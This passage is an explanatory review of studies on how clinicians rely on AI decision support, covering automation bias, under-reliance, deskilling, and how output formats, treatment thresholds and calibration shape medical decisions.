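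An eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues confirmed that AI redirects radiologists' attention. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This narrower attention does no harm when the AI has marked the right place, and the radiologists also detected cancer more accurately with AI support, according to RSNA (2025), the radiology society whose journal published the study.

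Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, examined how readers perform when the AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms while a camera followed their eyes, and six weeks later they read the same ones with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The error of omission on those was large, with the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) falling from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

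Less looking explains little of the drop in detection, though. On the cancers the AI left unmarked, readers fixed their eyes on a point 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That is about 6% less often, while detection fell by nearly half. More likely, readers often looked at the cancer and then dismissed it, perhaps because the AI had not marked it.

On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39%, up from 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these images, on which the AI displayed prompts scoring 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area when reading it alone, and only two did so with the AI. A score of 35 may have reassured them. In both groups of images, readers were less willing to call a woman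 back for more tests with the AI than without it. Every reader did the unaided round first, so some of that shift might have happened without the AI.

### Trust that outcomes fail to correct

An adviser that has been right many times earns some trust. Dratsch and colleagues made their first 10 suggestions correct to build this trust, but they had no comparison group that went without those correct suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much they contributed to the results. Such trust would do limited harm if operators withdrew it once outcomes began to contradict the advice.

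*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly sorted the patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 who were not. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

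The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 out of 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Share given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
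| Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices about whom to treat helped hide the error. At the average rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only about 14 of the other 30, because fewer of the others received a drug that worked. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would conclude that the AI was right. She would have to compare only the treated patients to discover that 70% recovered in both groups.

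In the second experiment, the ratings were 47 and 68, though the correct answer was 0. The AI's label does not explain all of that error, since people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The label accounts only for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. Neither experiment had a group whose labels came from a human colleague, so the same gap might have appeared without any mention of AI.

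Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Their final ratings are harder to excuse, because they still followed the label after 60 outcomes. Attitudes towards AI didn't help predict who would follow it. In the first experiment, how often physicians gave the drug didn't depend significantly on their general opinion of AI or on how reliable they thought this system was.

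### Giving accurate advice too little weight

Under-reliance is clearest in a large experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. They saw some cases with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both, and some with neither. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve them. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), also with 227 radiologists, reports a gain of about half a percentage point from the AI, with smaller gains for radiologists who were more accurate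 without it.

The participants' estimates moved towards the AI's, but Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how participants combined its evidence with their own. To illustrate these mistakes with an invented example, suppose that 10% of patients like the one a radiologist is assessing have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's output, taken alone, would also multiply the odds by four. If the output is based on something she missed, she should multiply again and reach 16 to 9, or 64%. If it is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence and her estimate should stay at 31%.

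In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made two mistakes when using an AI's predictions. They adjusted their own estimates less than the AI's evidence warranted, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also counted evidence twice, treating the AI's prediction as new information even when it reflected the same shadow they had already seen. The paper calls this signal dependence neglect. In its model, a radiologist who makes only the first mistake still does better with the AI than without it, but double counting can make her do worse. This probably explains why the AI helped when it was very confident but did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

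Trained operators may discount a better adviser because they don't know it is better. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment that found automation neglect, participants appeared to give the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be. Another proposed reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. The evidence for algorithm aversion is mixed. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* notes that other studies have found a preference for algorithmic over human advice, and that some have found no difference.

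Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how people weigh an algorithm's advice against another person's with how they weigh it against their own opinion. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's advice. People in one set of experiments moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, and general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's. So people can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still give it too little weight, because they prefer their own opinion to both.

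The same doctor can rely too little on right suggestions and too much on wrong ones without changing her habits. If she always moves her estimate halfway towards the suggestion, she moves it too little when the suggestion is right and too far when it is wrong. To reduce both errors, she needs some way of telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

### Whether expertise and training protect

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, expertise partly helped radiologists tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many images right as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, and did no worse when it was right. They were therefore judging the suggestions better, not just rejecting more of them. But wrong suggestions still led them to the wrong category more than half the time.

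In other studies, experienced people seem more reluctant to take advice in general. Rosbach and colleagues sorted their experts into four bands by years of practice and found that reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience. Their measure counts movement towards both good and bad estimates, so the result doesn't show that the more experienced experts chose better. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust the AI, more often changed to a wrong decision, and were more confident than the others whether or not the AI was accurate.

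Training in how AI works is the other obvious safeguard. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that was published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All 44 physicians, from several institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

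Physicians with the unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set, which had errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment, and 18.3 points for the top diagnosis alone. These figures are averages over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three with errors, the difference in those cases averaged about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI, although using it was optional.

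It would be easy to conclude that training is useless, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course might have prevented an even larger loss. There is a second complication. The control group had good advice, not no advice, so part of the gap is help that the other physicians never received. Without a group working unaided, the trial cannot separate the physicians who were misled from those who would have got the case wrong anyway. Its real finding is narrower and still worrying: 20 hours of training, including practice in criticising AI output, left these physicians a long way from immune. (The group has since tested a behavioural nudge as a remedy.)

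Comparable evidence from live care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and found no systematic difference. This counts against wholesale copying, although the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot entirely.

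### What repeated use changes

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two per participant, but clinicians may use the same system for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at one American health system as they used software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the software found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

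The fall could mean that radiologists learned how reliable the flags were, or that they stopped questioning them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit either explanation, because they had no independent diagnosis for comparison. The right rate of rejection depends on how many flags are false. Across studies of similar software, pooled sensitivity is 88% and pooled specificity (the share of clot-free scans correctly cleared) is 86%. If 150 of 1,000 scans contained a clot, software of that quality would flag 132 of them and also 119 of the 850 clot-free scans, so 47% of its flags would be false. Radiologists who rejected only 12% of those flags would be accepting far too many, though 12% might be about right for a more specific product.

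Even after years of shared experience, some of the radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them. How often they accepted flags had no clear relation to how experienced they were. At least one of these groups must have been using the software badly, unless their patients differed a great deal.

Long use of AI may also change what operators can do without it. In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on the live video, and randomised trials have found that it works. In one trial with 685 patients, the adenoma detection rate (the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer) was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. In a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with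 those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a loss of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The result drew wide attention as evidence of deskilling, the loss of an ability that a machine has taken over. As *Augmentation or erosion?* argues, the study's design is too weak to support that conclusion. The researchers did not randomise anyone, and something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. Once the software was in routine use, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. The association remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but adjustment can only account for factors that the researchers recorded.

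Even if the software did cause the fall in detection, the endoscopists may have lost a search habit rather than a skill. An endoscopist used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively when no box appears, and could perhaps recover the habit quickly once she noticed. Forgetting what a flat adenoma looks like would be much more serious. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it measured only detection and stopped after three months.

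Later work has not settled the matter. Medical Economics calls the pattern "already documented" among endoscopists, but the search for the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, last updated in August 2026, found no other direct study of it in any specialty. The review proposes regular audits of unassisted performance, but reports that it is unknown how often to hold them or how small a decline they could detect. A unit that wants to run these audits would need to measure its endoscopists' unassisted performance before it turns the software on.

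## Whether to show a score, a label or a recommended action

When a hospital switches on an AI system, it can choose the form in which its doctors see the model's output, though it cannot immediately change how experienced they are.

### One prediction in five forms

Suppose a patient in intensive care has sepsis and low blood pressure. The main treatments are fluid through a drip, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) and, later, diuretics, which remove excess fluid. A model has estimated the patient's risk of dying in hospital under each treatment plan. The table shows five ways to display the model's output, with invented numbers.

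| Form | What the screen shows | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Risk of death in hospital: 22%" | Decide whether 22% calls for action, and which action would lower it |
| Risk category | "High risk" | Choose an action, without knowing how far the patient is above the cut-off |
| Ranked list | "1. Up to 1 litre of fluid (18%). 2. One vasopressor (20%)." | Compare the plans, and think of any that the list leaves out |
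| Recommended action | "Give up to 1 litre of fluid" | Judge whether this plan suits this patient |
| Actions to avoid | "Avoid more than 1 litre of fluid" | Choose among all the remaining plans |

A recommended action leaves the operator less to do than a score or a label. This saves time, but an operator who works through the alternatives herself has more chances to notice that the model is wrong.

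In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they treated patients like this one on paper, with various AI displays. The physicians disagreed about how useful a predicted risk of death was. One thought death was the right outcome to predict, while another said doctors think more about how to get patients off vasopressors. A middling risk score led some to gather more evidence, for instance by giving a little fluid and watching the response.

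Listing a treatment without recommending it may also influence physicians' decisions, though the numbers here are small. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six physicians who saw no AI considered them.

### The treatment threshold

To get from a probability to an action, somebody has to set a threshold. Pauker and Kassirer worked out in 1975 where it should lie when no further test is available. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating somebody who has it, and H the net harm of treating somebody who does not. Treatment does more good than harm on average if

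p·B > (1 − p)·H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

If treating a sick person does 9 units of good and treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of the disease. Treating them all would do 900 units of good to the 100 who are sick and 900 units of harm to the 900 who are healthy, so treatment is worthwhile only when the chance is above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and lung cancer as examples. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

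The formula needs harm and benefit in the same units, so somebody has to decide how bad a side effect is compared with the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for the weight that a particular patient puts on the harms of treatment. In the example, the net benefit of 9 is a gross benefit of 10 minus a harm of 1, because sick patients suffer the side effects too. For a patient who minds the side effects three times as much, the harm is 3, the net benefit is 7 and the threshold is 30%.

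Suppose the model estimates this patient's probability at 20%. A screen that shows "high risk: treat" for any probability above a fixed cut-off of 10% gives her the wrong advice, and her doctor can't see why. If the screen shows "20%", the doctor can at least ask her how she feels about the side effects. A fixed cut-off can also be wrong for medical reasons. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient, so the threshold for treating that patient is lower.

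A label therefore reflects the values of whoever set the cut-off, which might be a developer, a guideline committee or the hospital. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, describe an anaesthesia system that recommended preventive drugs for patients at risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. They note that a hospital aiming to eliminate the problem would have to set lower thresholds and accept that more patients receive the drugs. This would change the recommendations but not the model or its predictions.

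Even a bare prediction reflects some value judgements, such as the choice of which outcome to predict. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, argues that descriptive output leaves more of the value judgements to the human but can still favour certain goals.

Language models can have such leanings even if nobody has written down a threshold. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment had patients consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot's advice leaned against medication and towards diagnostic tests, and the patients' records then showed less prescribing and more testing. Models from different developers varied widely in how strongly they leaned against medication, which the researchers take as a sign that the leaning reflects design choices and not the medical evidence. The variation shows at least that the models can't all be neutral, although one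 might still have the balance about right.

### Why a risk does not identify a treatment

Even with agreed values, the operator needs to know how much difference the treatment would make, as well as the predicted risk. In the example, suppose that the untreated disease does a patient 20 units of harm and that treatment prevents half of this, which gives the gross benefit of 10. If treatment prevented only a tenth, the gross benefit would be 2 and the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%. If it prevented nothing, no probability would be high enough to justify it. Two patients with sepsis may both have a 22% risk of death, but one may need fluid while the other already has too much of it in the lungs.

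A model that estimates the risk under each plan may not solve this problem, because its estimates come from past patients, and doctors did not choose those patients' treatments at random. Doctors usually withdraw vasopressors from people who are recovering, so the records will tend to show few deaths after withdrawal. The model could therefore recommend withdrawal for a patient who still needs the drug, unless it compares patients who were equally ill. This may be why, in the think-aloud study, many physicians disagreed when the AI suggested giving two of the patients neither fluid nor vasopressors.

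The best evidence from live care on adding a recommended action to a predicted risk comes from the anaesthesia model. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies in the same Dutch hospital. The first randomised 79 physicians, who treated more than 12,000 patients over two years. One group saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea on the screen throughout the operation, with no advice on what to do about it. These physicians gave more preventive drugs than the control group, but their patients had about as much nausea. *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription*, the trial's main report, gives an odds ratio of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10).

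In the second study, the researchers added a treatment recommendation to the same risk estimate and compared the periods before and after. This time the physicians substantially changed how they used the drugs, and nausea became less common, especially among high-risk patients.

Kappen and colleagues suggest several reasons why showing the probability alone had so little effect. Weighing a probability against everything else known about a patient takes effort, particularly for doctors who usually decide by intuition, and nausea may not be an anaesthetist's main concern during an operation. The comparison favours recommendations but is not conclusive, because the second study was not a randomised trial. Of its 42 physicians, 34 had also taken part in the first trial and had heard its results, which might have changed their prescribing even without the recommendations.

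### Recommendations in complex sepsis cases

Preventing nausea is a fairly simple decision, with well-tested drugs and an international guideline. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied a much harder one in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026). For each patient, their model finds the 100 most similar past patients and groups them by which of twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment they received. It then recommends the combination whose group had the lowest share of deaths in hospital. The groups average about eight patients each, so some of these shares may come from very few people.

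The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated how well patients would do under the AI's plans by giving more weight to those whose doctors had treated them as the AI would have. Survival counted as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in the severity of illness. The AI's plans scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

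The AI did worse in complex cases. Its plans scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors' decisions for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points lower for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Neither difference was statistically significant, but in both groups the AI did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did in the remaining patients. Severity alone made little difference. Patients with widely differing treatments made up 40% of the total, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed the AI's weakness in this group, who were probably the patients doctors most wanted help with.

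The second part was a randomised vignette experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, most of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. Each physician saw four to six complex cases and, for each one, chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. The researchers assigned each physician to one of three formats for the AI's advice and withheld the advice on one randomly selected case to measure unaided performance. Five intensive care specialists had rated every option without seeing the AI's output, and a decision counted as optimal if the chosen option had the highest rating for that case.

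| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | |

The single recommendation did best, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice. Physicians who saw it made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002). No format differed significantly from no AI, though the single recommendation came closest, with a lead of nine points (p = 0.077). The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings instead of counting optimal choices, found a weaker difference between the best and worst formats (p = 0.049). The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a single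 recommendation works better than a list of options to avoid, but only weak evidence that it works better than no AI.

Physicians with such poor recommendations reached 56.3% partly because they often changed the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. The researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and called a plan adjacent if it matched the AI's on one axis and was one step away on the other. Compared with their unaided choices, physicians chose adjacent plans less often when the recommendation was good (21.3% against 48.7%) and more often when it was poor (38.8% against 25.5%). Taken alone, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes is clear.

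Physicians typically kept the AI's fluid plan and changed its vasopressor plan. For a woman with sepsis from a kidney infection, the recommendation made them 24 percentage points more likely to choose a plan in which the vasopressor depended on how she responded to fluid. The model could not have suggested this because it had no conditional plans to choose from. In the earlier think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians responded similarly when the AI proposed a second vasopressor. They agreed that the patient might eventually need it, but wanted to try fluid first.

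The recommendation still caused some over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly what the AI proposed in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when unaided, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When the AI listed options to consider, physicians also moved towards its plans, whether those were good or bad, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Lists of options to avoid had almost no effect when correct, because physicians seldom chose those treatments anyway. When the list wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

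The researchers think a single recommendation takes little effort to read and so leaves more attention for the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. This explanation is plausible, but when the AI's advice was poor, physicians may instead have done well by moving only part of the way towards it, without recognising the error. In those cases, plans adjacent to the recommendation were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones, so a good treatment was often one step away. That pattern may be luck, because there were only six cases, and the researchers added this analysis after they had collected the data. If a model's mistakes were further from the best treatment, moving part of the way towards its advice might be harmful.

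### Flags and recommendations from a biased model

An earlier experiment seems to favour the opposite design. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers varied his race and religion at random, so the same emergency might involve a white man for one participant and a Black man for another.

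Some participants had no AI. The others saw output from one of two language models. The researchers had deliberately trained one of these models to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Half of the designs were prescriptive, with messages such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The rest were descriptive and showed only a flag for risk of violence, or no flag.

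Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the groups differently. Prescriptive advice from the biased model raised clinicians' odds of calling the police by about half for African-American men (odds ratio 1.54) and Muslim men (1.49), and had similar effects on non-experts. Descriptive flags from the same model produced no significant difference.

The next table shows how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants would do so. An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

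| | Prescriptive, unbiased model | Prescriptive, biased model | Descriptive, unbiased model | Descriptive, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags had less influence than recommendations in every comparison, including those with the unbiased model. Non-experts did not significantly follow flags from either model, so flags seem to have influenced them less whether or not the model was biased. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but ignored the biased model's. Adam and colleagues guess that this was because the biased model suggested the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found excessive. If so, clinicians were reacting to the number of flags and may not have noticed the bias at all.

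The study measured unequal treatment, not whether each decision was correct, so it can't show how much ignoring accurate flags harmed participants' decisions. It also doesn't prove that flags remove all of a biased model's effect. For African-American men, the clinicians' odds ratio was 1.54 with recommendations and 1.12 with flags, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

### What could reconcile the two experiments

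The experiments conflict less than their main findings suggest, because they compared different formats. Every format in the sepsis experiment named treatments, so no group saw a risk alone. The hotline experiment compared a risk alone with a recommended action, but did not test a list of options. Nobody has yet compared a flag, a list and a recommendation for the same decision.

The decisions also left different amounts of room for adjustment. A physician can accept the proposed fluid and postpone the vasopressor, but a hotline worker choosing between an ambulance and the police must either follow the advice or reject it. People choosing between two actions follow a recommendation more often when its wording is more forceful.

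How well people perform without help probably also matters. Unaided participants in the hotline experiment already treated the groups equally, so on that measure a biased AI could only do harm. In the sepsis experiment, unaided physicians found an optimal treatment less than half the time, so even a mediocre suggestion might help if it made them look at the case again.

The errors may also have differed in how easy they were to spot. A specialist can see from the chart that a patient with a blood pressure of 80/45 still needs her vasopressor. A suggestion to call the police for one man may look reasonable, and only somebody who compares many calls would see the bias. If this is right, a recommended action would be safer where the operator can check it against the patient and adjust it. A descriptive flag would be safer where there are few options and the model's likely errors form a pattern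 that no single case reveals. Both conclusions are hypotheses that fit two experiments, and a fair test would vary the format and the type of error together.

### Matching the output to the decision

Work on skin cancer shows that a form of output can also fail because it doesn't match the question the clinician has to answer. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 raters, mostly dermatologists and dermatology trainees, to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. One display gave the AI's probability for each diagnosis, another gave a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses.

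The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while neither of the other displays improved it. The malignancy score would not be expected to help, since "84% malignant" does not distinguish a melanoma from the two other malignant diagnoses. The researchers note that the score might work well for deciding whether to take a biopsy. The similar images did contain relevant information, but raters had to work out the diagnosis from them. Raters took 16.5 seconds on average with the images, compared with 4.6 with the probabilities, and looked at fewer of the images over time.

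The most useful display could also mislead raters. When the researchers altered it to put a random wrong diagnosis first, the typical gain of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3, and raters at every level of experience were susceptible. Raters saw all seven probabilities but still treated the top one as a recommendation, and those who changed their diagnosis nearly always switched to the AI's first choice. The lower ranks had some use, since raters who disagreed with the AI tended to keep their own answer if it came second or third. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a later review, lists studies with other displays, including one that showed the top three diagnoses, so results from this field don't all describe the same kind of help.

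The number of options can also affect a decision. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), 402 US physicians considered two cases with an existing plan, such as another short course of an opioid for back pain. Physicians who saw one alternative drug switched to it in 44% of decisions, and those who saw two or more switched in 62%. Three or four alternatives led to no more switching than two. In a well-known older experiment, however, physicians were more likely to keep the existing plan when they had two alternatives than when they had one.

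The trial shows that a longer list moves people away from their current plan. It involved no AI, and the researchers had made sure that every alternative was appropriate and that the drugs were about equally good. The trial therefore doesn't show whether people would notice a bad item on the list, as physicians in the sepsis experiment had to. Given the sepsis result, it isn't enough to justify choosing lists over single recommendations.

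There is less evidence on how to word recommended actions. *Digital solutions to optimize guideline-directed medical therapy prescription rates*, a 2024 consensus statement by European cardiologists, describes alerts with specific treatment advice for heart failure. The alerts increased prescribing of the recommended drugs in one study but not in another. The successful study compared the alerts with no alerts, so the increase could have come from the specific wording or simply from being reminded.

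Newer designs often pair a risk with a next step. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated system for psychologists, shows a coloured risk gauge beside advice such as "Schedule confirmatory interview". An interview is sensible in an uncertain case because it produces new evidence. On the same screen, the psychologist can confirm the AI's advice with one click but must make an extra declaration to override it. The declaration is meant to discourage impulsive changes, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing even when the AI is wrong.

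### What an actionable suggestion should state

An operator who receives a recommended action needs enough information to carry it out and to recognise when she shouldn't. The sepsis display came fairly close to providing this. It showed the treatment ("stop IV fluids and wean all vasopressors", in one example), a period of four hours, and an explanation that the advice came from the outcomes of 100 similar patients. It didn't show when the model had last received data about the patient or when the advice would not apply. The table lists the four items, with an invented example of each.

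| Item | Example | Has anybody tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "Give 500 ml of fluid, then measure blood pressure again" | Yes, against other formats in the sepsis and hotline experiments, and in live care in the unrandomised nausea study |
| Its urgency | "Within the next hour" | Not separately: the sepsis recommendation included a time limit, but no group saw it without one |
| The data and their time | "Blood pressure from 14:10, blood tests from 06:30, no weight recorded" | Not separately: the sepsis recommendation named similar patients but gave no times |
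| When it does not apply | "Not for patients with fluid on the lungs" | Not in any of these studies |

The display should show how urgent a recommended action is, because a correct treatment can be given at the wrong time, as the physicians who postponed the second vasopressor recognised. Urgency is separate from whether the suggestion should interrupt the doctor, since advice for the next four hours can usually wait until she has finished her examination.

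The data matter because a model may produce a confident-looking output from information that is old or missing. The nausea model often lacked the type of operation, which the hospital recorded only as free text. The software then estimated it from the surgical department and other details. This was a reasonable solution, but an anaesthetist who saw only "60%" would not have known that part of the figure was a guess, although she knew perfectly well which operation was under way. A line that named the missing item would have told her where her own knowledge was better than the model's. (How reliable the estimate is, given complete data, is a separate matter that needs its own display.)

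Physicians in the sepsis experiment asked for some of this information and more. Twenty-three wanted a causal explanation of the advice, 13 wanted references to the medical literature, 12 wanted more specific advice and 10 wanted to know which clinical features the AI used. However, providing what they asked for may not improve their decisions.

Exceptions are the hardest item to write, because designers have to know in advance where the model fails. The sepsis researchers suggest that the system could flag complex cases using the same measures that revealed its weakness, such as a wide spread among the plausible treatments. The model can calculate that spread for each new patient. But this would have flagged about 40% of the patients in their records, and doctors might not take that many warnings seriously. They might also read the absence of a flag on the other 60% as a guarantee that the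 recommendation was safe.

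## How to show how reliable a suggestion is

A warning that covers 40% of patients gives a doctor only a rough idea of when to doubt an AI. A number can be more exact, but the designer has to decide what it should describe. Suppose an AI suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia for a breathless patient. The screen might show the system's overall accuracy ("right in 85% of cases"), its confidence in this case ("60% confident"), or its record on similar cases ("right for 22 of 40 patients like this one").

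Overall accuracy may help a doctor decide how far to trust the system in general, but it is the same for every patient, so she can't use it to decide which suggestions to doubt. Confidence varies from case to case, which makes it potentially more useful, but it comes from the same model whose reliability is in question. The record on similar cases is a count of the model's successes and failures, so it can reveal overconfidence, but it is limited by its sample size. If a model was right for 22 of 40 similar patients, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 70%. A looser definition of "similar" would enlarge the sample, but the added patients would be less like the current one.

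Confidence is also easy to confuse with risk. A 22% risk of death is a prediction about the patient, and it may be accurate. For a yes-or-no outcome the two are linked, since a 10% risk of sepsis means 90% confidence that the patient does not have it.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement proves true. If a model's risks are calibrated, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk will have the disease, as will about 70% of those given a 70% risk. To check this, an investigator groups past predictions by the stated risk and counts how many patients in each group had the disease. The table does this for 1,000 invented patients with suspected sepsis.

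| Stated risk | All patients with sepsis | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 of 600 (10%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| 30% | 90 of 300 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| 70% | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated over all patients only because two errors cancel out. In every row, it understates the risk for older patients and overstates it for younger ones. Suppose treatment does more good than harm above a risk of 15%. A doctor who trusted the stated figures would leave the 200 older patients in the top row untreated, although their real risk is 18% and 36 of them have sepsis. To find this error, somebody has to count the outcomes for older patients separately, and for a small group it may take a long time to collect enough cases.

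A model can also be calibrated without being informative. Of the 1,000 patients, 220 had sepsis, so a model that gave all 1,000 a risk of 22% would be calibrated but wouldn't help clinicians decide whom to treat.

### What people do with these figures

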